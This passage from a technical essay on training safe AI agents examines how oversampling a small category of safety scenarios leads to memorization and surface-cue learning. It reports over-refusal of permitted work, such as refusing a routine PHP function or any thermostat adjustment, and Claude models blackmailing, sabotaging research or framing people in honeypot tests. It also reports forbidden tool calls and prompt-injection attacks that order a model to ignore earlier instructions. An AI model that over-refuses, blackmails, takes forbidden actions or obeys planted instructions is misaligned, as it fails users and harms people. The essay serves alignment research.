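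They also added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, to a set of people with one biography each. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own data had not changed. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the varied data had to have a similar form. A device category that sits among 9,960 varied scenarios in the same format may benefit from their variety, which would make duplication less risky than it would be on a set of 40 alone.

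O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) moved closer to ordinary fine-tuning by starting from pretrained models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught the models invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One training version repeated the statement in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with normal expectations.

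They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and graded the answers twice. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only restated the fact. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often restate the fact but not apply it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. This held for both models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and for Qwen3-4B when all its parameters were trained.

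More repetition didn't close the gap. O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated training from 24 steps to 192 and saw no consistent improvement on questions that require applying the fact. To check whether varied examples helped just by showing the model the kind of conclusion being tested, they also trained on 24 prompts that only recalled or restated the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. The pattern appeared with all three random seeds.

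Repetition also did more damage to earlier lessons. After being taught twenty facts in a row, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained only on repeated statements, and 46% when trained only on varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. When the model had completely forgotten a fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained a fact it had learned later. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down a server might bring up a later lesson about oxygen concentrators.

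Shuffling should prevent most of this damage, because duplicated device trajectories are mixed in with thousands of others, whereas O'Neill and colleagues trained on one fact at a time. They also note that 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, so some of the forgetting may come from the size of the change.

### A small repeated share in a large corpus

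The closest experiment to oversampling a category with few examples comes from pretraining. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) drew 90% of the training tokens from text that appeared once and 10% from a smaller set that they repeated. They kept the 10% fixed and varied the size of the set, which changed the number of repeats. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very many times did little damage to performance, but the cases in between did severe damage. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

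They explain this with some rough arithmetic. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly and becomes as weak as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favours the trade. With the device category's 3.9% share, the same trade gives 0.961 × 2.2 = 2.11, which is worse than 2.0, so training would favour only a smaller sacrifice.

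Even a smaller drop in general performance can hurt an agent. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the worst number of repeats, the model's general loss was like that of a model about 15% smaller, but its ability to copy text from earlier in its input fell to that of a model a third of its size. Agents copy text constantly, for example when they put a device's identifier from a tool result into the next call.

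*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and more realistic training lengths. The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million. At 155 repeats, the larger model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. If the most harmful number keeps falling as models grow, thirty repeats could be well within the harmful range for a model with billions of parameters.

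But the harm also depends on how much text the model has to memorize. For the 344-million-parameter model, the most damaging repeated set was about 4.5 million tokens. Forty device trajectories of 5,000 tokens each come to only 200,000 tokens, and a model with billions of parameters has far more room for them. Memorizing them would probably use little of its capacity, so wide damage to the agent's other abilities seems unlikely. A developer who duplicates fifty categories of this size at once would have a repeated set of 10 million tokens and less reason to rule out such damage.

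A related pretraining study, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), found that the penalty from overfitting grows faster than the number of repeats, and is steeper for larger models and smaller sets of distinct text. It also found that repeated tokens remain useful as this penalty grows.

### When test scores hide the problem

A developer who only checks accuracy may miss memorization during fine-tuning. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems similar to the training data. But the model's perplexity on the reference solutions, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability, was about four and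 a half times as high after ten passes.

| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar mathematics tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The accuracy losses are small, about two points, but they appear where the test differs from the training data. Ruan and colleagues also found that the ten-pass model gave less varied answers. They attribute this to SFT, because each step lowers the probability of every alternative to the reference token, including those that would also lead to a correct answer. In the oxygen scenario, an agent might check the device notes or ask the user what the plug powers. Thirty repetitions of a trajectory that checks the notes would make the agent less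 and less likely to ask the user, which is a problem in a house where the notes are empty.

They recommend one to four passes and choosing the model version with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity has not risen too far. Three passes over the developer's pool would follow that advice for 9,960 scenarios but far exceed it for the other 40.

Ruan and colleagues offer two remedies for developers who still want the extra passes. The first multiplies each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so text the model knows well counts for less. After ten passes, this method scored 60.9% on the less similar tests, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. The second averages the weight changes from the third and tenth passes, and it scored 61.4% on those tests and 78.5% on GSM8K.

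A rising loss on unseen text isn't enough reason to stop training, though. In the experiments where repetition improved reasoning, Kopiczko and colleagues saw this loss rise while test scores were still improving. They suggest stopping when the model has almost fully memorized its training answers, which it had done after sixteen passes whether the set held 200 examples or 3,200.

### Signs to watch in the device category

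The average loss over the whole pool won't show this, because 40 scenarios hardly affect it. The developer should track the device category separately and compare its training loss with the loss on a few held-out device trajectories. If the training loss is near zero and the held-out loss is climbing, the developer should test for recitation.

The most informative check is to change a seed so that the right action changes too. Suppose the developer edits the device notes so that "guest room 2" powers a fan and a plug called "office" powers the concentrator. An agent that has learned to read the notes will switch off the fan and leave the office plug on, while one that has memorized the trajectory will leave the fan running and switch off the concentrator. Refusals triggered by single words need a separate check, because a model can pick up that habit without being able to recite any training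 example.

In RL there is no fixed text to recite, so the sign of memorization is that the agent gets full marks on every attempt at the seeds but still fails in unfamiliar homes.

How much these experiments should influence the developer depends on what the agent still has to learn. Noor, O'Neill, Allen-Zhu and their colleagues all tested information that a model could get only from its training text. A pretrained model has already learned that a person on oxygen needs the concentrator running, so the agent doesn't have to extract that fact from 40 trajectories. It needs the habit of checking before it acts. The reasoning experiments, whose results were more favorable to repetition, are closer evidence for training habits. None of these studies trained an agent to avoid harm.

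## Do models learn surface cues when a category's examples look alike?

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a small category without memorizing any of its text. Suppose all 40 device seeds involve a thermostat. In each one, the user asks the agent to turn the heating down, and the device notes mention someone the cold would endanger, such as a newborn. In the training trajectory, the agent leaves the heating on and tells the user why. The agent could learn to read the notes, but a rule of never adjusting thermostats would fit all 40 seeds equally well. An agent that learned this rule would refuse an ordinary request to lower the heating overnight.

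In this category the word "thermostat" is a *surface cue*, meaning a word, position or format that goes with a label in the training data but does not make a case harmful. Researchers usually call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it in computer vision and language processing, where models have relied on features as simple as word length.

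### Why training favours the cue

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition for learning a cue as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

Here x is a prompt, z is its label (harmless or attack), and φ(x) is a surface feature, such as whether a certain word appears. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In words, the surface feature predicts the label much better than the intent behind the prompt does.

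Taken literally, the condition can't hold if the labels are correct, because intent then predicts them perfectly. It makes more sense if "intent" means whatever the model can work out about intent at that point in training. A model can easily detect a word, but recognizing a danger may require combining facts from several tool results. The model can therefore learn the cue even when the cue predicts the label no better than the danger does.

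*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a surface cue fits most examples, the loss on those examples flattens, which leaves little signal for learning the feature that matters. The same thing happens in RL, where an agent that never touches a thermostat gets full reward on every attempt at the 40 seeds and so learns nothing more from them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, observed a reasoning model learning surface cues as they trained it with RL to refuse harmful requests. In the first 40 steps, the model mostly tied refusal to the formatting around the prompt. From about step 40 to step 100, it shifted towards tying refusal to sensitive words, and it refused more and more harmless requests even though the reward was already close to its maximum. After that, the training signal fell sharply.

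### What duplication and benign counterparts do to a cue

Suppose the rest of the developer's pool happens to include ten harmless thermostat scenarios, in which the agent should change the temperature. The table shows how often the rule "never turn a thermostat down" would be wrong in training.

| Thermostat scenarios in a pass | Agent should leave the heating on | Agent should turn it down | Rule is wrong |
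|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds and 10 harmless scenarios, once each | 40 draws | 10 draws | 20% |
| Seeds ten times, harmless scenarios once | 400 draws | 10 draws | 2.4% |
| Seeds and 40 benign counterparts ten times, other harmless scenarios once | 400 draws | 410 draws | 51% |

Duplicating the seeds or weighting their loss adds no variety, so it strengthens whatever cue they share. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) sketches the theory for a simplified network, which learns a cue at a speed set by the difference between how often the cue appears with each label. In the example, that difference starts at 30 scenarios in 10,000, or 0.3%. Duplication raises it to 390 draws in 10,360, or 3.8%, so such a network would learn the cue about twelve times as fast. With the benign counterparts included, the difference is almost zero.

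A good counterpart changes only the fact that creates the danger. In one seed, the user asks for 10 °C during the working day and, according to the notes, a newborn is at home with a sitter. The counterpart has the same house, tools and request, but according to its notes the sitter takes the baby to its grandparents at eight, so the right action is to set the thermostat to 10 °C. The agent can no longer use the words "thermostat" or "newborn" to predict what to do, so it can lower its loss only by working out whether anyone will be in the cold.

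### What a defence learns from narrow data

Li and colleagues tested whether models learn such cues from narrow safety data. They studied defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page. They compared the original Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with versions fine-tuned by two published methods. StruQ trains a model to obey only the part of the prompt reserved for instructions, and SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that ignore the planted instruction. Both methods train mostly on blatant attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and these attacks tend to come late in the prompt.

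The tests contained only harmless prompts, and each was meant to vary a single feature. To test position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table gives the percentage results for MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 62.0 |
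| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.7 | 2.3 | 48.6 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, including when a response broke off early, so "refused" is a little imprecise here. In the prompts behind the Llama rows, the second question was in the field that both defences reserve for data. The models had learned not to obey anything in that field, so part of the refusal is the defence working as designed. The Mistral prompts put both questions among the instructions, and the rate still rose from about 2% to 62% and 90%. That is strong evidence that the models had learned to reject whatever comes second.

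Li and colleagues' evidence on trigger words is weaker than their summary suggests. They report there that a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%. In the test, they gave every system 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, and asked whether each prompt was an attack. Three of the four fine-tuned models wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of the prompts, compared with 3% to 7% for the original models, and the fourth flagged none. The large jump came from LakeraGuard, a separate filter, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of these. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% after the trigger words were deleted, so the words account for only about 11 points. Deleting them cut false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's filter.

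Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. Their averages over three sets of exam questions fell by 9 to 19 points. Almost all of these averages match the results of the two-question test, so they include the second questions that the models failed to answer. On first questions alone, the defences lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points on MMLU and by at most 6 on GPQA. The defences lower accuracy on ordinary questions somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the topics.

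Li and colleagues attribute these failures to training data with little variety. They did not vary the data or repeat any of it, so their results don't show how much duplication worsens a model's reliance on a surface cue. The developer has only the arithmetic and the simplified theory above to estimate that.

### Trigger words and over-refusal

A very small group of examples can teach a model a surface cue, even in a huge training set. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all 940,000 of its supervised training examples. About 250 of them correct questions that falsely assume who invented something, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied true claims in the same format, telling users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. A few other examples,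 which refuse to give confidential details about the iPhone 13, led the model to refuse ordinary questions about the phone.

Murray and colleagues then retrained models with different numbers of the false claims and of correctly answered true claims. Adding true claims, which serve as benign counterparts, reduced the wrong denials, as did removing false claims. Every version still rejected over 90% of false claims, so adding true claims did little to weaken the behaviour the developers wanted.

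An automated search in the same study found similar failures in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine PHP function, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. This resembles an agent balking at the word "thermostat", but the search doesn't measure how common such failures are, and nobody outside the company can check which training examples caused this one.

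Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals. They took harmless requests that each of eight models refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that the models had not reacted to changed refusals by at most 2 points. They also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of requests that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost always answered. This raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did. The words that trigger refusal differ from model to model, so a developer can't reuse a list made for another model.

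The closest evidence on agents comes from *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote each of 1,000 agent tasks into four versions with the same tools and workflow. The versions varied separately whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but lacked permission, and completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but had permission.

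Some of those failures are ordinary mistakes rather than refusals, but one pair of models suggests that most are not. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. The uncensored version was also much less safe on the routine-looking tasks that weren't permitted (66.4% against 97.4%), so removing the caution altogether doesn't solve the problem. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% safety and completed 58.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, so an agent can be as safe as GPT-5.5 with far fewer of these failures.

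### Do benign counterparts work?

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer the clearest test. They used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help with retrieving documents from one legally. They then took a Llama 3 model whose safety behaviour had been removed and trained it to refuse the harmful prompts. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before this training and all of them afterwards. It still refused 71% when general harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the training loss.

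They then compared training on Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 harmless instructions, with training on 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up requests. The table shows the results for the same Llama model, in per cent.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
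| Database queries refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The model trained on matched examples over-refused far less, with about a ninetieth of the data, but it still refused most of the hard OR-Bench requests and complied with somewhat more of the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a rough method whose errors can't account for a gap between 96% and 1%.

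The counterparts had to be close to the harmful examples. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the counterparts with one or more details dropped, refusals on an ordinary chat benchmark rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. For the developer with the thermostat seeds, this suggests writing each counterpart from a particular seed, because general smart-home requests would probably help much less.

To find the cues, Liu and colleagues hid one word of a harmful prompt at a time and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests around the words that changed it most. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on these requests cut the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts from 48.7% to 28.0% in SFT and from 74.3% to 28.7in RL. The share of harmful requests that the model blocked fell from 90.2% to 85.9% in SFT and from 99.9% to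 98.4% in RL. Harmless requests built around random words did worse in SFT, where the model refused 35.3% of harmless prompts and blocked 80.2% of harmful ones.

Both studies trained chat models, so the evidence for agents is more indirect. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model that edits an agent's reasoning just before each action. Its training data included reasoning that led to harm, reasoning that wrongly stopped permitted work, and sound reasoning that it should leave unchanged. Across ten agents, completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 points on average, and safety on unpermitted tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5 completed twice as many of the permitted tasks that looked risky, with no loss of safety on the unpermitted ones that looked routine, but its safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Training on both kinds of error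 seems to help agents distinguish permitted from unpermitted tasks, though Yang and colleagues trained only the editing model this way, not the agents.

Their four versions also include a harmful scenario without the cue, which benign counterparts leave out. An agent trained with benign counterparts learns that a thermostat can be safe to adjust, but if it has seen danger only around thermostats, it may still switch off the unlabelled plug that powers the oxygen concentrator.

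### Cues in generated variants

Generating variants doesn't automatically remove surface cues. Suppose one prompt template produces all 360 variants, and the device notes in each end with a sentence beginning "Please be aware". If the harmless scenarios come from another source and lack that sentence, the agent can learn to stop whenever it sees those words. This could be worse than duplication, because the houses, people and devices change across variants and that sentence may be the only thing they share. Generators do repeat phrases like this, and the simplest protection is to use the same generator and template for the harmful scenarios and their harmless counterparts. Hiding one phrase at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with words, would help the developer find any remaining cues.

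### Behaviour that depends on the training context

A whole setting can also act as a cue. If all the seeds share one system prompt, one simulated house and one list of tools, the agent may learn to be careful only in that setting.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this kind of dependence with harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to food, but it gave some when the same questions had a maritime theme, including 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip. They also fine-tuned a model on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. That model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary testing, but 22.3% of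 the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code data.

Further training on harmless data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model looked normal on the standard questions, but with the Python format it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

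All of this concerns bad behaviour learned from bad data. Safe behaviour learned from a narrow set of seeds might be tied to its context in the same way, but that is a guess. There is some evidence that safe behaviour depends on the setting. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests as plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to forbidden tool calls when the models had tools. Gupta didn't examine the models' training data, so the cause may not be that their safety training consisted mostly of chat.

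If an agent's careful behaviour depends on the setting of its seed scenarios, testing it in that setting won't reveal the problem. An agent trained on 40 thermostat seeds from one simulated house could pass tests on new thermostat scenarios in that house but fail in a real house with a different system prompt and heating app.

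## What must differ for a new scenario to teach something new?

Variants protect against narrow learning only if they change the parts of a scenario that the agent would otherwise rely on. The table lists versions of the oxygen scenario, from an exact copy to a new kind of situation. The last column gives a shortcut that would still earn the agent full marks in each version.

| Change | Example | Shortcut that still works |
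|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same house, request and notes | Recite the trajectory |
| Rewording | The user asks for "a smaller power bill", and the notes mention a "breathing machine" | Never touch "guest room 2" |
| New setting or tools | A rented flat with another app, where the concentrator is on a plug called "hall" | Leave on any plug whose notes mention breathing |
| New decision | The same flat, but the notes add that the relative has gone home and taken the concentrator along | Read the notes in homes and nowhere else |
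| New kind of situation | An agent closing unused cloud servers finds an unlabelled one that relays a clinic's alarms | None of the above |

The order reflects how much the agent must understand to get every version right, which has little to do with how much text changes. One extra line in the notes may be enough to require a new decision, as in a benign counterpart.

The last row is risky for a developer who has few scenarios in a category. A scenario about servers no longer concerns household devices, so counting it towards the category's 400 draws makes sense only if the agent also applies the principle to plugs and thermostats.

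### Scenarios like the test, and advice about someone else's problem

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried training data at both ends of this range. They wanted to remove a failure that Anthropic had found in fictional tests, where Claude models sometimes harmed people to protect themselves or their goals. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in one test. Their main measure was how often, on average, a model misbehaved in three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt it with a harmful shortcut, in this case blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22%.

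They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the unethical option. Although the scenarios were new and closely matched the tests, the rate fell by less than a third, to 15%.

Better responses to the same kind of scenario did far more. Kutasov and colleagues sampled the responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The new responses reasoned about the ethics of the situation, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the temptation. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The pattern held when they trimmed the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number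 of examples doesn't explain it.

Finally, they moved the dilemma from the model to the user. In one training example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, suggests different levels of approval for different risks, and says the people who run the grid should decide. Claude faces no temptation in this example and has no action to take.

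| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful shortcut taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger honeypot set. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

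No experiment varied the distance from the test while holding the quality of the responses fixed, so these results don't show that a distant scenario teaches more than a close one. Claude had also rewritten the advice responses to fit the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, and most of the benefit depended on those responses. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than no training at all. Leaving out a separate step that improved the prompts gave 2%, which is within the margin of error.

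Other work also finds that reasons matter. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on safety data. When the reasoning was removed from the training answers, two models' average scores on safety tests, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5% to 44.4% and from 19.1% to 33.7%. The smallest model's score fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. *ThinkSafe* removed the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, whereas Kutasov and colleagues switched that reasoning off and improved the explanation that the user sees.

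In one experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses, affordability for one model and support for America for the other. It then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of cheese preferences, and each generalized to the value in its own documents. Forty trajectories in which an agent leaves a plug on are similarly ambiguous, because they also fit a rule of never touching plugs. Stating the agent's reason in the trajectory rules out that interpretation, and the developer can add the reason without writing a new scenario.

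Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the text least like the test. It contained no agent scenarios, only documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which concerned blackmail. In one series, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later RL.

Other work has also found improvements that carry over poorly to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team of AI agents developed a defence against prompt injection by repeatedly scoring it on a single benchmark. The defence closed 70.9% of the remaining gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had never seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

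Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their new honeypots with a small set repeated to the same length. Their results therefore show a limit to what close variants achieve with plain responses, but not that repetition would have done worse.

### The same request in different surroundings

One of their experiments falls between repetition and new scenarios. They ran RL on a model whose safety environments covered many topics but nearly all had the same form: a user sends a harmful request, with a short system prompt or none. For comparison, they kept the users' messages but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which were meant to describe circumstances that would make the request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task.

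Mixing these versions with the plain ones made the model improve faster on the honeypots, by a margin that Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant when reporting the results, though their introduction calls the reduction substantial. The honeypots involve an agent acting alone with tools, which none of the training environments did. Some of the new system prompts also bore on the decision itself, so tools and formatting may not account for the whole gain. A developer could vary the 40 device seeds in a similar way by keeping the user's message about the electricity bill and changing the app, the list of devices and the instructions from the company that runs the agent.

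The most detailed evidence on changed surroundings comes from agents learning ordinary tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models by SFT on generated tasks in invented apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging. They controlled the number of apps (A), the number of task instructions per app (T), and the number of different starting databases per instruction (S). With S = 4, the agent gets the same instruction in four different states of the app. They compared these choices at the same total number of tasks, usually with one pass over the data, so the number of training updates was nearly fixed.

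The 9-billion-parameter model did best with 8 apps at 64 to 512 tasks, and with 64 apps from 4,096 tasks. The best number of databases per instruction also rose, from one up to about 512 tasks to two up to about 4,096 and four beyond that. With enough data, the agent learned more from an old instruction in a new state than from a new instruction.

They then compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One used 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The other used 64 apps with 128 instructions each, and paired each instruction with four databases containing more irrelevant records. The table shows success rates in per cent.

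| Test | Model size | More instructions | More apps and databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (phone-assistant tasks) | 4 billion | 38.4 | 45.0 |
| AppWorld | 9 billion | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| AppWorld | 27 billion | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| New generated apps | 4 billion | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| New generated apps | 9 billion | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| New generated apps | 27 billion | 64.0 | 68.0 |

The second recipe had a quarter as many distinct instructions and did better in every comparison in the table, though the largest model gained almost nothing on AppWorld. The recipes differ in three ways, so we can't tell from the table how much the repeated instructions contributed.

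Szot and colleagues summarised all their runs in one formula:

predicted score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

Here D is the amount of data in each database, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and databases. The second describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as the instructions per app increase. On the largest training runs, which they left out of the fit, the formula's average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

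Read literally, the results from Szot and colleagues would favour few apps and one database per instruction for a device category with 400 draws. I doubt this is right, because those small budgets were all the fine-tuning their models got, while the device agent also practises general tool use on 9,960 other scenarios. They also measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they avoided harm to people the request doesn't mention. Their irrelevant records do have a close parallel in safety, since an agent that has only seen houses with three plugs may miss the note about oxygen in a house with sixty.

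### Variety in wording and in reasoning

Rewording is the easiest change, and its value depends on what the model has to learn. Models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies could use the facts in them only when the biographies had been reworded. The evidence on whether rewording helps models refuse harmful requests is mixed. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) separated variety in safety data into wording, harmful intent and attack tactics, and found that each kind made a fine-tuned chat model safer.

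The pattern is less consistent in Wu and colleagues' comparison with older datasets. AART and ATTAQ had some of the least varied wording, but attacks from HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded only 2% and 1% of the time against models trained on them, compared with 2% for Wu and colleagues' own data. The rates were 7% and 9% for HH-RLHF and WildBreak, which had more varied wording. On another test, AdvBench, Wu and colleagues' data did best (9%) and HH-RLHF by far the worst (46%). The datasets differ in much more than wording, so a count of distinct words is a poor guide to how safe a model will become.

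A new scenario that only reads differently may teach little, because a model can treat very different texts as nearly the same thing. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) collected 1,494 attack prompts from 32 research papers and recorded a chat model's internal state as it read each one. Prompts from different families of attack often produced similar states. The researchers then trained the model on prompts whose internal states were far apart, and compared this with training on randomly chosen prompts. With 100 prompts, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 test attacks after training on the spread-out set and 461 after training on the random set. The spread-out set led to more refusals at every size they tried, but never by more than two percentage points. The number of prompts mattered much more. Going from 50 random prompts to 100 raised refusals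 from 125 to 461, although this also gave attacks a larger share of the training data.

Training examples can also add variety by showing different responses to the same scenario. In the oxygen scenario, separate examples set in the same house could show the agent reading the device notes, asking the user what "guest room 2" powers, or noticing from the power history that something runs there day and night.

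Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this idea on puzzles and mathematics in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. From one pool of correct solutions, they chose two sets of the same size, one with widely varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, then gave both models the same RL. On puzzle types absent from the fine-tuning data, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model trained on varied solutions. Over the whole test, that model solved 1,133 problems that the other missed and missed 53 that the other solved.

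They also found a likely cause. Before RL began, the model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other model, but it more often produced the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs, on 54.7% of 64 mathematics prompts compared with 46.9%. Likewise, an agent that knows several ways to discover the concentrator should succeed at least occasionally in unfamiliar houses, which gives RL successes to reinforce.

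All of their solutions had passed a correctness check, which matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) measured how varied models' reasoning was during RL and found that variety alone was a misleading sign of how well they would generalize. One Llama model looked the most varied on mathematics, but most of its varied responses contained reasoning that did not faithfully support the answer. The models that generalized best had the widest range of faithful reasoning. For a safety developer, a trajectory in which the agent leaves the right plug on for an invented reason adds variety without adding faithful reasoning.

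### How many scenarios is a family of variants worth?

Survey researchers have a similar problem. Interviewing ten people in each of 40 households yields less information than interviewing 400 people from separate households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Their correction for this gives an *effective number of scenarios*, an estimate of how many independent scenarios a set of similar ones is worth. For m seeds, k versions of each (including the seed) and a similarity r between versions of the same seed, it is

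effective number = mk / (1 + (k − 1)r).

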